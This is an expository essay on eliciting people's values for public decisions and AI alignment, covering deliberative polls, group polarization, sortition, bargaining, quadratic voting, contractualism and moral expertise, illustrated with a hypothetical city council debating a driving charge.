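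This rule is cautious, but it leaves the charge undecided while the children keep breathing the fumes. The result also depends on which procedures count as good. If only one counts, everything it supports passes, but adding enough others would probably rule everything out.

A range keeps more of the information. If the same person valued a mug at $3.12 when choosing and $7.12 when selling, an analyst could say that it is worth between those amounts to her. A policy that gave her the mug would be worthwhile if it cost $2 and not if it cost $9, but her answers would not settle whether it was worthwhile at $5. The same approach would suit the developer whose raters favoured the cycle route under one wording and the car park under the other. The range of gaps between the two options' scores includes zero, so the chatbot might do better to describe both options than to recommend one. Thoma thinks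 indeterminate rankings more faithfully represent people whose attitudes are themselves indeterminate.

The council still needs a decision about the charge. If several answers are equally defensible, it could choose a procedure for its fairness, such as letting each side pick one report, giving residents the two in random order, and then holding a vote. Thoma similarly allows policymakers to bring in outside values where people's own attitudes leave a gap, provided they do so openly and under democratic control. Some researchers would go further and replace individual preferences with norms that people negotiate. A fair procedure gives residents who lose the vote a reason to accept the result. It helps Ruth much less in working out what she herself values, because the Ruth who would have read the reports in the other order doesn't exist and so can't have been treated unfairly.

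For questions about Ruth's own life, I find Carlsmith's view most plausible: people partly create their values by reflecting. On this view, Ruth makes a commitment when she settles on the charge, and there may not have been an answer inside her for the council to find. She can still be wrong about how many children have asthma or whether the charge would cut traffic, and she can regret the person she has become.

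The danger is that whoever chooses Ruth's reading list then helps to make her values. That could be a campaign group, or an AI that has learned which report to show her first. She has to read one report first, but the council can tell her who chose the order and why. Before recording her answer, it could also ask her to hear the other case from someone who read the other report first.

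## Does group deliberation produce better answers?

A *deliberative poll* brings people together with others who have heard the opposite case. James Fishkin, a political scientist at Stanford University, began developing the method in the late 1980s to find out what the public would think about an issue if people had time, balanced information and opponents to talk to. His laboratory has run more than 150 of these polls, according to *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026), which uses the results as a standard for judging how chatbots influence people's views.

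Suppose Ruth's council held a deliberative poll on the charge for driving into the city centre. It would first survey a random sample of residents, as in an ordinary poll. An advisory committee with members on both sides would check a booklet of arguments for and against the charge. The residents would then meet for a weekend in randomly assigned small groups. A trained moderator would take each group through the arguments without revealing an opinion, and the group would agree on questions for a panel of experts who disagree with one another. Finally, everyone would fill in the original questionnaire again, in private. A control group would answer both questionnaires but stay at home, so that the council could tell how much opinion had shifted for other reasons, such as the news. Nobody would vote, and the groups wouldn't have to agree about the charge, whereas members of a citizens' assembly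 or citizens' jury try to reach a joint recommendation.

### America in One Room

The best-known recent example is a long weekend of discussion in Dallas in September 2019, completed by 523 registered voters from around the United States (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021, *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*). Participants rated 47 policy proposals from 0 to 10 before and after the weekend, and a control group of 844 answered essentially the same questions. The parties were extremely divided on 26 of the proposals, meaning that at least 15% of Democrats had chosen one end of the scale, at least 15% of Republicans had chosen the other, and most other members of each party who took a side leaned toward their party's end.

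After the weekend, the average Democrat and the average Republican were closer together on 22 of these 26 proposals. By the researchers' count, the change was statistically significant on 19, or on 20 when compared with the control group. The parties moved significantly closer on only five of the 21 less divisive proposals.

Some changes were very large. Republican support for making undocumented immigrants return home before applying to come back legally fell from 79% to 40%. Democratic support for giving every newborn child a government bond fell from 62% to 21%. In *Can deliberation save democracy?*, Bzdek recounts Fishkin's explanation that many Republicans had believed undocumented immigrants paid no taxes and might be a source of crime, while many Democrats had not considered what the bonds would cost. If so, these participants may have cared about the same things before and after deliberating,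 and only corrected their beliefs about the facts.

Both parties became more opposed to forced returns, and the gap between them narrowed because Republicans moved further. On the Green New Deal, a plan for large public investment in renewable energy and infrastructure, the gap grew slightly. According to Persuasion's *Deliberation Can Save Democracy*, all 26 proposals became less divisive, but in the 2021 paper that is true only of people who started at 0 or 10, the ends of the scale. Although they could move in only one direction, so could people in the control group who started there, and the difference between the two groups was significant on all 26 proposals.

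Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024), in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, asked participants about the 26 proposals again ten months later. They combined the answers into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative):

| Subject | Before | Just after | Ten months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 4.34 | 3.17 | 4.01 |
| Environment | 4.04 | 3.91 | 4.12 |
| Economy | 4.26 | 4.79 | 4.34 |
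| Health care | 4.03 | 3.79 | 3.81 |
| Foreign policy | 3.87 | 2.87 | 3.71 |
| All 26 proposals | 4.14 | 3.87 | 4.05 |

People had mostly returned to their earlier policy views, except on health care. Compared with the control group, the long-term effects "appear to wash out". Feelings about the other party had warmed by 13 or 14 points out of 100 over the weekend, but that change faded too.

Voting was different. A year after the event, participants preferred Joe Biden to Donald Trump by 28 percentage points, compared with 4 points in the control group. But the two groups differed before the event. Participants were better educated, and their policy scores were 0.33 points more liberal than the control group's, a bigger difference than the 0.27 points they moved over the weekend. Fishkin and colleagues adjusted for such differences and still found that participants near the centre-left were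 more likely to choose Biden than their earlier answers predicted. They attribute this to a "civic awakening", because participants also followed the campaign more closely and were more likely to think that their opinions were worth hearing. Even if they are right, a vote for either candidate is not evidence of better judgment.

### A deliberative poll about chatbots

In October 2023, Meta used the same method to consult the public about AI. Broxmeyer (2024), Meta's governance director, writes in *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* that the aim was to discuss principles that chatbots could reflect. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab and the Behavioral Insights Team helped run it. According to the lab's *Navigating the Future of AI*, 1,545 people took part in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. They discussed how human-like a chatbot should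 be, which sources it should use, whether it should answer everyone the same way, and whose perspectives it should offer.

Developers otherwise leave these questions to raters comparing pairs of replies, and the forum let people argue about the principle first. But some of the statements were predictions about how chatbots would affect people. MediaPost's *Stanford, Meta Find Chatbots Are Ready for People* reports that agreement that people will feel less lonely with AI chatbots rose from 31.3% to 38.9% in Germany and by 10.6 points in Spain, but hardly at all in Brazil. Participants also became less worried that chatbots would stop students from thinking critically. These answers show that participants left more hopeful about the technology, rightly or not, but they don't show a developer what people value.

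Meta makes chatbots and chose the subject, so it had an interest in the outcome, even though academics ran the poll. The choice of question can matter as much as the briefing. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2025) describes a later forum in which people deliberated on how AI agents, systems that carry out tasks for a user, should provide "proactive, personalized experiences". Participants who preferred an agent that waited for instructions would have had to challenge the premise of the question.

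### What would count as a better answer?

Both polls show that opinions changed. We need a standard other than the change itself to judge whether the new opinions are better, and researchers have tried several.

Knowledge is the easiest standard to apply, because factual questions have right answers. Hewitt and colleagues cite earlier deliberative polls in which participants knew measurably more afterwards. In America in One Room, participants were no better at saying which party controlled each house of Congress right after the weekend, but they were better ten months later, which suggests that some had begun to follow politics on their own. Knowledge improves an answer that rested on a mistake, as the Republicans' beliefs about taxes seem to have done. But knowing more doesn't guarantee that people have learned the facts that matter most. For example, a resident could get full marks on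 a quiz about asthma without ever hearing about the cleaners who drive in at night.

Another standard is whether a group's rankings fit together. A group of perfectly consistent people can still have circular preferences. Suppose the council's options are to do nothing, to buy cleaner buses, or to charge drivers, and residents fall into three equal camps:

- charge, then buses, then nothing
- buses, then nothing, then charge
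- nothing, then charge, then buses

Two-thirds prefer the charge to the buses, two-thirds prefer the buses to nothing, and two-thirds prefer nothing to the charge, so whatever the council does, most residents would prefer another option. This can't happen if everyone's ranking is *single-peaked*. This means that the options can be put in one order, such as from the least to the most restrictive for drivers, so that each person likes options less the further they are from their favourite in either direction. The third camp's ranking doesn't fit this pattern because it puts the strictest option ahead of the middle one. If its members ranked the buses second, the buses would beat both alternatives.

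*Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (List, Luskin, Fishkin and McLean, 2013) measured, for each of several deliberative polls, the largest share of participants whose rankings were single-peaked along the same order. That share tended to rise after deliberation, especially on less prominent issues and among people who seemed to have learned more. Participants seem to have come to agree on what the disagreement was about, though they did not generally agree more about which option was best. This helps anyone who has to make a decision from their answers. But a booklet that lists the options from mildest to strictest could produce the same result by suggesting that order to everyone. The answers would still be easier to combine, but the organisers would have decided what the issue was.

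Discussion can also reduce the effect of a question's wording on people's answers. In *Political Preference Formation* (2004), James Druckman gave people framing problems like the one about the disease that threatens 600 lives. Some then discussed the problem in groups where everyone had read the same version, and others in groups where members had read different versions. The framing effect largely disappeared in the mixed groups but was more likely to survive in the others. Druckman and Kjersten Nelson had found much the same in *Framing and Deliberation* (2003), using newspaper articles about campaign finance. People seem to need to talk with someone who has read the other version. This is a problem for deliberative polls, where everyone reads the same booklet. The booklet gives both sides of each proposal, but if it always describes a road charge as a tax, nobody in any group will have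 read a version that calls it a fee.

America in One Room did poorly on durability, which was one of the tests of a genuine preference. Fishkin and colleagues reply that memories fade, and that a government consulting the public wants to know what people think when the arguments are fresh. This is a good reply if participants drifted back because they forgot what they had learned, since their September answers were then the better informed ones. But participants may also have softened their views because they had spent three days with likeable opponents, and hardened them again among their friends, and the scores would look the same either way.

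Participants typically rated the event close to 10 out of 10 on most of the evaluation questions. More than 90% strongly disagreed that their moderator had sometimes tried to influence the group, which is evidence against manipulation by moderators. But a participant can think the weekend was excellent without thinking that it brought her closer to her own values. A more direct test would be to wait a year, show participants their unlabelled answers from before and after the weekend, and ask which they stand by.

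### Does the discussion do the work?

A deliberative poll gives participants a booklet, access to experts, time to think and conversation with each other, so any of these could cause a change in opinion. If reading and thinking were enough, a council could get the same result without paying to bring participants together.

Robert Goodin and Simon Niemeyer, in *When Does Deliberation Begin?* (2003), studied a citizens' jury that considered the future of a controversial track through rainforest in Queensland, Australia. The 12 jurors visited the site and heard witnesses before their formal discussions. Their attitudes changed more in that first stage than in the discussions. Goodin and Niemeyer concluded that much of deliberation happens inside people's heads. But with so few jurors and only one issue, the work is closer to a case study than an experiment. The discussions also came second,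 when attitudes had less room to change, and jurors who know they will soon have to argue may think harder about what they hear.

Fishkin and colleagues cite experiments that suggest the opposite. In deliberative polls that tested each part of the process separately, people who only received information changed their opinions little or not at all. The two findings may be compatible, since walking along a track and questioning witnesses are much more engaging than getting a booklet in the post.

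In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) separated reflection from discussion in an experiment with 1,173 Americans. Everyone read a short neutral account of a policy, such as work requirements for Medicaid, and rated it on a seven-point scale. For the next seven minutes, some watched an unrelated video, some wrote down their views and how an opponent might reason, and others did a similar exercise with a chatbot. Everyone then discussed the policy by text in groups of three.

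People who had watched the video moved by an average of 0.70 points during the discussion, which suggests that talking matters. Those who reflected with the chatbot changed more beforehand and less in the discussion. By the end, people in all three conditions had moved about equally far from their first rating, between 0.73 and 0.79 points. So reflection seems to have made some of the change happen earlier without increasing the total. Since everyone had read about the policy before giving a first rating, the experiment can't show how much the information contributed.

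In the video group, 17.4% of people changed their rating after watching something irrelevant. The average change across the whole group, ignoring direction, was 0.24 points. Some of the change in any deliberation must likewise be unrelated to the discussion, and reporting only how far people moved will make that change look like reflection.

The type of reflection may matter too. Fernbach and colleagues asked people to explain step by step how policies such as cap-and-trade for carbon emissions would work (*Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*, 2013). People then admitted that they understood the policies less well than they had thought, and they took more moderate positions. Listing reasons for their position did not have the same effect. If the effect of explaining were reliable, the council could simply ask Ruth to explain how a charge would reduce traffic.

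The second half of the result has not held up well. In *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation* (2021), Jarret Crawford and John Ruscio ran three preregistered replications with more than 1,000 people. Explaining a policy again lowered people's confidence that they understood it but left their positions as extreme as before. Li and colleagues found a similar split with their writing exercise, which involved more than explanation. People who wrote by themselves rated their understanding lower than the video group did, yet their positions became slightly more extreme. This shift fits the earlier finding that people who argue for a swapped opinion move towards it.

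Moderation would not always be an improvement. If Ruth came to believe that she should use her bicycle lights every other night, her view would be more moderate, but she would still be in danger.

### When discussion makes things worse

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that discussion usually pushes people further in the direction they already leaned, which he calls the *law of group polarization*. Members of a group that leans one way mostly hear arguments for that side, including some that are new to them, and they also want one another's approval. Sunstein, David Schkade and Reid Hastie tested this in *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2007). About 60 people from two Colorado cities, liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs, discussed climate change, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions with others from their own city. The liberals became more liberal and the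 conservatives more conservative, and views within each group became more alike.

Deliberative polls avoid most of these conditions. The groups are mixed, the moderator raises arguments nobody has mentioned, and participants never have to announce their final view. These precautions seem to work. Luskin, Sood, Fishkin and Hahn (2022), in *Deliberative Distortions?*, studied small groups in 21 deliberative polls and found no routine or strong tendency to move towards an extreme, or towards the initial views of the more socially advantaged members. Fishkin invented the method, so an independent check would be useful. Still, the Colorado result looks like a reason to deliberate in mixed groups rather than to avoid deliberation.

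How unequal influence is also depends on the rules. In *Gender Inequality in Deliberative Participation*, Karpowitz, Mendelberg and Shaker (2012) had groups of five discuss how to redistribute money. Women generally spoke less than men and had less influence. The gap disappeared when women were few and the group had to be unanimous, or when women were the majority and the group decided by majority vote. A council that asked residents to deliberate without setting any rules would probably hear too much from some of them.

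The organisers' own influence is harder to detect. Luskin and colleagues could compare hundreds of small groups, but all the groups in a given poll had the same booklet and the same experts. If those were slanted, every group would lean the same way, and comparing the groups would not reveal the slant. For this purpose, America in One Room was a single trial, regardless of how many people came to Dallas. Its participants moved left on four subjects and right on the economy, which makes a crude political slant less likely, but a different committee might have chosen different facts about immigration. Organisers could test for this by giving half the groups a booklet from a second committee. If the two halves reached similar views, the council could trust the result much more.

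Groups can also reach moral verdicts that their members don't hold individually. Keshmirian, Deroy and Bahrami (2022), in *Many Heads Are More Utilitarian Than One*, presented dilemmas in which someone breaks a moral rule to benefit a larger number of people. Participants judged each case alone, then together in groups of four or five, then alone again. The groups were more willing to accept the violation than their members were alone, before or afterwards. In a second experiment, people's anxiety fell when they talked, and the researchers suspect that being with others makes approving of harm less stressful.

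The experiment can't settle whether the groups were judging more clearly. Someone who thinks we should always save the greater number may conclude that they were, while someone who thinks the discomfort was a response to a real wrong will conclude that they were judging less clearly. The experiment does show that a jury's joint verdict can differ systematically from its members' private answers. A deliberative poll records only the private answers, whereas an AI developer who asks a panel to write rules together will get the joint verdict.

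### Who should be in the room?

A panel's considered judgment can represent the public's only if the panel resembles the public in the ways that matter. Organisers usually choose members by *sortition*, a lottery with quotas. They must first decide which characteristics get a quota. *Maximally Random Sortition* (2026) gives an example in which exactly 50 of 100 members must be women and between 20 and 23 must have a college degree. Many different lotteries can meet the same quotas, and details of the software often determine which one is used.

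In *Understanding Human Perception of Representation in Citizens' Assemblies*, Kalayci, Varsamis and colleagues (2026) ran two surveys of the British public, of 1,151 and 576 people. Respondents repeatedly chose which of two imaginary assembly members would represent them better. They cared most about whether the person shared their politics. For an assembly on climate change, they also cared a great deal about whether the person was as worried about the climate as they were. Both mattered more to them than age, sex, ethnicity, education and region, the sort of characteristics organisers normally use.

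Demographic quotas did little to balance panels' levels of climate concern when Kalayci and colleagues tested them. They drew 250 panels of 40 people from their own respondents under each of several sets of quotas. With no quotas, an average panel would have needed to give about 3.8 of its 40 seats to people with a different level of climate concern to match the whole pool. Quotas for seven demographic characteristics left that figure at 3.8, and adding a quota for party reduced it only to 3.6. A quota for climate concern itself reduced it to 1.4.

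These results concern who people feel represented by, not who would deliberate well. When the researchers asked what else would help, the most common suggestion was that members should be good at listening, open to others and constructive, and no census category measures those qualities. Setting quotas for opinions is also circular, because Ruth's council would have to ask residents what they think of the charge before they have deliberated. Ruth supported the charge in March and opposed it in June, so the quota she counted towards would depend on when the council asked her.

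## What can negotiation show that a survey cannot?

Deliberation is meant to change people's minds by giving them reasons, whereas negotiation settles terms between people who still disagree, and each side usually has to give something up. Participants in a deliberative poll can support everything they like, but a negotiator who insists on everything will probably get no deal. What negotiators are willing to give up can therefore show how strongly they care about each issue.

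### Trading one issue for another

Suppose the council will pay to improve a vacant lot and an empty shop if two neighbours, Ana and Ben, agree on what to do with them. Ana wants a playground on the lot and a library in the shop. Ben wants parking on the lot and a repair workshop in the shop. A yes-or-no survey would show only that they disagree about both sites. But Ana cares mostly about the lot, and Ben cares more about the shop. When each divides 10 points between the sites by importance, Ana gives the lot 8 and the shop 2, while Ben gives the lot 3 and the shop 7.

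If Ana and Ben toss a coin for each site, each gets 5 points on average. If Ana instead decides about the lot and Ben about the shop, she gets 8 and he gets 7. Both do better, although neither has changed their mind about anything.

In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a rule for choosing between possible deals. The *Nash bargaining solution* is the deal that maximises the product of the two sides' gains, compared with what each would have if they failed to agree. Without a deal, Ana and Ben get nothing, so their gains are simply their points:

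| Outcome | Ana | Ben | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana decides both | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben decides both | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Ana decides the shop, Ben the lot | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| A coin toss for each site | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| Ana decides the lot, Ben the shop | 8 | 7 | 56 |

The rule selects the trade. It also gives the same result whatever scale each person uses, so Ana would gain nothing by multiplying all her points by ten. For the same reason, we can't use it to learn whether Ana would enjoy a playground more than Ben would enjoy the parking, since her 8 is only a comparison of the lot with the shop.

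### Why negotiators misreport

A survey could also ask Ana and Ben to divide ten points between the sites, but they would have little reason to answer carefully because their answers wouldn't affect the outcome. In a negotiation, what they say does affect the outcome, which gives them a reason to take care but can also give them a reason to lie.

Suppose they can divide both sites, and Ana falsely reports 4 points for the lot and 6 for the shop. The rule still gives her the whole lot, because Ben's report shows an even stronger preference for the shop. But it also gives her a share *s* of the shop, to maximise

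(4 + 6*s*) × 7(1 − *s*).

The product is highest when *s* is one sixth. Ana's real total rises from 8 to 8.33, while Ben's falls from 7 to 5.83. Anyone who believed her report would also think she cared most about the shop.

Ben can gain by lying too. If Ana is honest and he reports 6 for the lot and 4 for the shop, he gets the whole shop and a sixth of the lot, which is worth 7.5 points to him. But if they both lie this way, the rule gives Ana the shop and Ben the lot. She gets 2 points and he gets 3, which is less than either would get on average by tossing a coin for each property.

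Lying is also risky for someone who doesn't know what the other side wants. If Ana had reported 2 and 8 to an honest Ben, she would have got five-sevenths of the shop and none of the lot, a share worth only 1.4 points to her.

### Paying for votes

Most groups are too large for everyone to negotiate with everyone else. *Quadratic voting* makes people trade between issues without needing a partner. Each person has a budget of credits to spend on votes. The total cost of a person's votes on an issue is the square of the number they cast, so one vote costs 1 credit, two cost 4 and three cost 9.

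Suppose a voter cares about an issue by an amount *u*, thinks each vote has a probability *p* of changing the result, and could use each credit elsewhere for a benefit of *c*. Buying *v* votes gives her a net benefit of

*puv* − *cv*²,

which is highest when *v* = *pu* / 2*c*. If *p* is the same for every issue, her votes are proportional to how much she cares. With 100 credits each, and allowing fractions of votes, Ana would buy 9.7 votes on the lot and 2.4 on the shop, while Ben would buy 3.9 and 9.2. Each would win the site they cared about more. If every vote cost the same, both would spend everything on one site.

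According to *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting* (2024), the statistician Steven Lalley and the economist Glen Weyl proved that if voters agree on *p*, the quadratic price is the only one of its kind that maximizes total benefit. In practice, people may think one issue will be close and another is already lost. They would then save their credits for the close one, so their votes would reflect their expectations as well as their values.

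In *Who cares?*, Cavaillé, Chen and Van der Straeten (2024) tested quadratic voting as a way of asking survey questions. They randomly assigned a representative sample of Americans to one of three ways of giving opinions on ten policies. One group rated how strongly they favoured or opposed each policy, a second also rated its importance to them personally, and a third spent 100 credits on votes. Afterwards everyone had chances to act on their opinions, for example by giving money to a gun-control group or writing to a senator about the minimum wage.

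Ordinary ratings predicted this behaviour reasonably well. Adding the importance question helped, and quadratic voting gave the most consistent improvement. This is good evidence that a budget helps reveal how much people care, because it was tested against what they did afterwards. But the votes decided nothing, so the improvement came from having to compare the issues rather than from the risk of losing anything. Cavaillé and colleagues also warn that some people may find the task too demanding, and that two people who spend nine credits on a policy may not care about it equally.

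The evidence that quadratic voting leads to better decisions is weaker. Casella and Sanchez (2017), in *Democracy and Intensity of Preferences*, recruited 647 Californians to vote on four real ballot proposals. The participants voted normally and divided 100 points among the proposals by importance. About half then used a simplified version of quadratic voting, in which they could cast four ordinary votes or fewer, heavier ones. The results on all four proposals were the same as under majority voting.

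Casella and Sanchez then simulated 10,000 elections by repeatedly drawing voters from this group, under four assumptions about how people use their votes. On average, a minority won at least one proposal in 30% of the simulations. Measured in the participants' own points, quadratic voting achieved 98% of the possible improvement over random decisions and majority voting achieved 94%, a difference that was not statistically significant. In 31% of the simulations where a minority won something, total welfare was lower than under majority voting.

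One reason may be that participants concentrated their votes too much. Forty percent put all their votes on one proposal, while theory recommended this for only 24%. Departing from the optimal strategy may matter little in some systems, though. Casella, Gelman and Palfrey's *An Experimental Study of Storable Votes* tested a system in which people can save votes for the decisions they care about most. It found that results in the laboratory were almost as efficient as theory predicted, even though participants did not follow the optimal strategy.

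### Agreements that nobody makes

An AI system can affect millions of people, who can't all negotiate the rules it follows. Some philosophers and AI researchers instead ask which rules people would accept, or could reasonably refuse. This approach is called *contractualism*.

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon argues that an act is wrong if any set of principles that no one could reasonably reject would forbid it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* explains that we apply this test by comparing individuals' objections one at a time. If a principle burdens me, but every alternative would burden someone else more, I can't reasonably reject the principle.

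Ruth wants to send through traffic down the next street, and in a real negotiation she might get her way because the residents there are poorer and have less influence. Under Scanlon's test, they can object that they would have to breathe the fumes from two streets' traffic, while Ruth would otherwise only keep the traffic she already has. They can also object that she chose their street because they were poor, since Scanlon allows people to reject a principle that fails to respect them. Their objections seem stronger than hers.

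This gives a plausible answer in a case where information about the traffic might not have changed Ruth's mind. But someone had to judge whose objection was stronger, and Ruth may judge differently. We can use the test to argue about her plan, but not to find out what anyone values. The test also doesn't let many small objections together outweigh one large one. In *Contractualism*, Suikkanen lists the theory's treatment of groups of different sizes among the common criticisms of it.

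Zhi-Xuan and colleagues apply contractualism to AI, arguing that developers should not try to build a system that maximises everyone's combined preferences. Their reasons are partly that nobody has a way to compare those preferences that everyone would accept, and partly that no developer has an incentive to serve everyone impartially. They propose that the people affected negotiate norms for each role that AI systems play. For example, a self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, and a personal assistant should help its user without harming other people. People can agree on such rules while disagreeing about what matters most in life, just as they can agree on a trade.

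They don't think that failure to agree would always be serious. If two groups want different assistants that hardly affect anyone else, each can have its own. Where a system could seriously harm outsiders, they hope that people will at least agree on minimum safety standards. They also suggest using norms that people would agree on if they negotiated, which avoids the burden of actual negotiations. But working out those norms requires knowing what people want and how much they care, which is what the negotiation was supposed to reveal.

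Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, suggest how an AI could approximate such agreements. It could bring people together to bargain, simulate the bargaining, or follow a rule that earlier agreements support. Each method has a cost, so the AI should choose the one with the highest expected value of

product of everyone's gains − cost of the method.

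In one example, a town bans noise after 10 p.m., but everyone near a New Year's Eve party has agreed to the noise. An AI that treated the ban as a substitute for the neighbours' agreement would allow the party.

Subtracting a cost makes the formula's result depend on the scale used to measure each person's gain. Nash's rule alone works with any scale, because multiplying Ana's points by ten multiplies every product by ten and leaves the order unchanged. With the cost subtracted, an AI could switch from following a rule to running a simulation that uses more resources just because someone changed the scale. Developers would need to decide what one unit of each person's gain is worth before they could use the formula.

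Levine and colleagues tested language models on 240 cases, such as whether an AI agent should open a protected file belonging to a colleague it can't reach. Half the cases were hard, because breaking a common rule would benefit everyone involved. Models told to follow rules did badly on these, while models told to simulate a negotiation got nearly everything right but wrote the longest answers. Models told to pick a method to suit the case fell between the two. However, the researchers had based the correct answers on what a simulated negotiation would recommend. The experiment shows that models can reason this way when told to, but not that the real owner of the file would have agreed to its being opened.

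### People who are absent and values that aren't for sale

Ana and Ben could both benefit from a deal that sends the new car park's traffic past Carla's house. If Carla isn't part of the negotiation, the product of the gains leaves her out. Future generations can never take part, and they have nothing to offer us in return. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that theories based on bargaining for mutual advantage therefore imply that we owe them nothing. Scanlon's version avoids this, because we can still ask whether people who will suffer from a leaking power plant could reasonably object to it. He also suggests that trustees could speak for animals, though a trustee has to guess what an absent party would say.

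Bargaining can also fail when everyone is present. People sometimes regard a value as *sacred*, meaning they refuse to trade it for money or other material benefits. *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict* (Ginges, Atran and colleagues, 2007) describes experiments on this with Palestinians and Israelis. It reports that violent opposition to a proposed compromise over a sacred issue increased when the compromise came with a material incentive, and that opposition fell when the other side made a symbolic compromise over one of its own sacred values.

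Points can't represent this kind of value well. If Ben's parents had run the shop all their lives and he would not sell it at any price, giving it 7 points, or even 70, would wrongly suggest that enough of something else could compensate him. An offer of money might insult him, while an apology or a plaque with his parents' names might persuade him to talk. Atran and Axelrod surveyed people on different sides of the Israeli–Palestinian conflict and interviewed their leaders. In *Reframing Sacred Values*, they argue that changing how the parties frame such values can help to resolve disputes.

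But a refusal to trade is hard to interpret, because Ben might call the shop sacred just to get more for it. If he gives it up as soon as someone offers enough parking, he was probably bluffing, but if a larger offer makes him angrier, he may well mean it.

### What a settlement reveals

Suppose Ana gets the lot and Ben gets the shop. If both were honest, the trade shows only that the lot matters more to Ana, relative to the shop, than it does to Ben. Ana may still care more about the shop than the lot. If her real points had been 4 for the lot and 6 for the shop, and they couldn't divide the sites, Nash's rule would have chosen the same trade, with a product of 28 against 18 for the opposite one.

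The exact terms also depend on what each side can do without a deal. Suppose Ana's points are 8 and 2 again, but Ben's cousin owns a garage, which would give Ben 6 points if the talks failed. If they can divide the sites, Nash's rule now gives Ben the whole shop and a third of the lot. He gets 8 points and Ana gets 5.33, although neither person's values have changed. An observer who knew Ana's points but didn't know about the garage would conclude that Ben gave the lot 7.5 points and the shop only 2.5. The observer would have mistaken Ben's bargaining power for a strong interest in the lot.

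Patience has a similar effect. In a well-known model by the economist Ariel Rubinstein, two people take turns proposing how to divide something that loses value to them each time they fail to agree. If Ana loses 20% of the value with each delay and Ben loses 10%, Ana gets only about 36%, even if she makes the first offer. She may be impatient because her children have nowhere safe to play. In that case she does worse because she cares so urgently, and an observer who looked only at her share would think she cared less.

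Negotiated rules for AI would be open to the same misreading. If users accept a chatbot company's terms because they need the chatbot for work, this shows that they prefer those terms to having no chatbot, but not that they think the terms are right. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recognise this problem. They require either that people bargain from a fair starting position or that nobody could reasonably reject the resulting standards, so someone has to decide what is fair before the negotiation can begin.

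The council could learn more about Ana and Ben by offering them several packages and watching which ones they turn down. It would need to give them equally good alternatives to a deal and plenty of time. If Ana still gave up the whole shop to keep a small part of the lot, the council could be fairly confident that the lot mattered more to her.

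## Do experts judge questions of value better than other people?

Bridgers wanted carefully selected and trained people to help write an AI's constitution, including experts from diverse cultural backgrounds. Whether these experts deserve more say than anyone else depends on what they are experts in. Suppose Ruth's council is still undecided about the charge for driving into the city centre and appoints a panel of a traffic engineer, a moral philosopher and the imam of a mosque there.

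The engineer can predict how far the charge would cut traffic, and the council can later count the cars to see if she was right. Her expertise covers how to reach a goal, not which goal to choose. Singer (2015) recounts in *From Moral Neutrality to Effective Altruism* that Bertrand Russell made this distinction, holding that once people have settled on a goal, whether a policy serves it is a scientific question. A resident who worries most about the night cleaners can accept all the engineer's figures and still oppose the charge.

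The philosopher can examine the arguments. If the argument for the charge is that people should pay for the harm they do, he can point out that the same argument applies to wood stoves, and ask whether the council would accept a charge on those too.

The imam knows that many families drive in for Friday prayers. He can probably tell whether they would see an exemption as a courtesy or feel singled out by it, even if he couldn't write down a rule for judging this. Philosophers call this *tacit knowledge*, and Priaulx, Weinel and Wrigley (2014), in *Rethinking Moral Expertise*, build their account of expertise around it. The council can check what he says by asking the families, some of whom may disagree with him. But his expertise is in what the families value, and the families could be wrong about the charge.

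Few people would object to relying on an engineer for traffic figures or on an imam for what his congregation thinks. Relying on a philosopher to judge questions of value is more controversial.

### Can anyone be an expert on right and wrong?

In the middle of the twentieth century, leading British philosophers denied that moral philosophy could guide people's actions. A. J. Ayer thought that moral theories were only analyses of what people were doing when they made moral judgments. C. D. Broad wrote that moral philosophers had no special information about right and wrong.

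Singer (1972) disagreed in *Moral Experts*, arguing that someone who knows moral concepts and arguments, and has plenty of time, should reach a sound conclusion more often than someone without that knowledge and time. He reasoned that a good person can't simply follow society's moral code, because no society has a perfect, undisputed one and values conflict. For example, someone overpaid by a rich man must choose between telling him and giving the money to famine relief. To decide well, people have to gather facts, work out which ones matter, combine them with their moral views, and watch for their own bias, such as a wish to keep eating meat.

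Gilbert Ryle argued that telling right from wrong is a matter of caring, not knowledge, since nobody can forget the difference. Singer replied that caring is necessary but not enough, because many well-meaning people throughout history have done harm.

Part of the advantage Singer describes is having time to think. Ruth could have it too if the council paid her to spend a month on the question, so his argument supports both consulting philosophers and giving citizens time to deliberate.

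Moral philosophers disagree with one another, which makes their judgment less useful on the questions that divide them. If they split evenly on whether the charge is fair, and there is a right answer, then half of them are wrong, and the council would do no better by following one at random than by tossing a coin. They may still agree, correctly, that many arguments other people find convincing are bad.

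The objection that nobody can check a philosopher's judgments about value is harder to answer. A chess player who claims to be an expert has to win games, and the engineer has to get the traffic roughly right. A philosopher who is wrong about fairness may never find out, so neither he nor the council can learn from his mistakes. *Why moral philosophers are not and should not be moral experts* (2011) rejects the argument from disagreement and the argument that we have no clear way to identify moral experts, although its own conclusion is sceptical.

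Philosophers mostly agree with Singer. *An Empirical Perspective on Moral Expertise* reports a survey of 4,087 philosophers in 96 countries, the vast majority of whom believed that moral expertise exists and that philosophical training helps people acquire it. This is weak evidence, because people trained in a field would presumably believe in its expertise whether or not it was real.

Deferring to an expert also has drawbacks even when the expert is right. If Ruth supports the charge only because the philosopher does, she can't explain it to the cleaners who will have to pay, and she won't know what to think when the council proposes to double it. And if the council surveys her to find out what she values, it will learn the philosopher's values instead.

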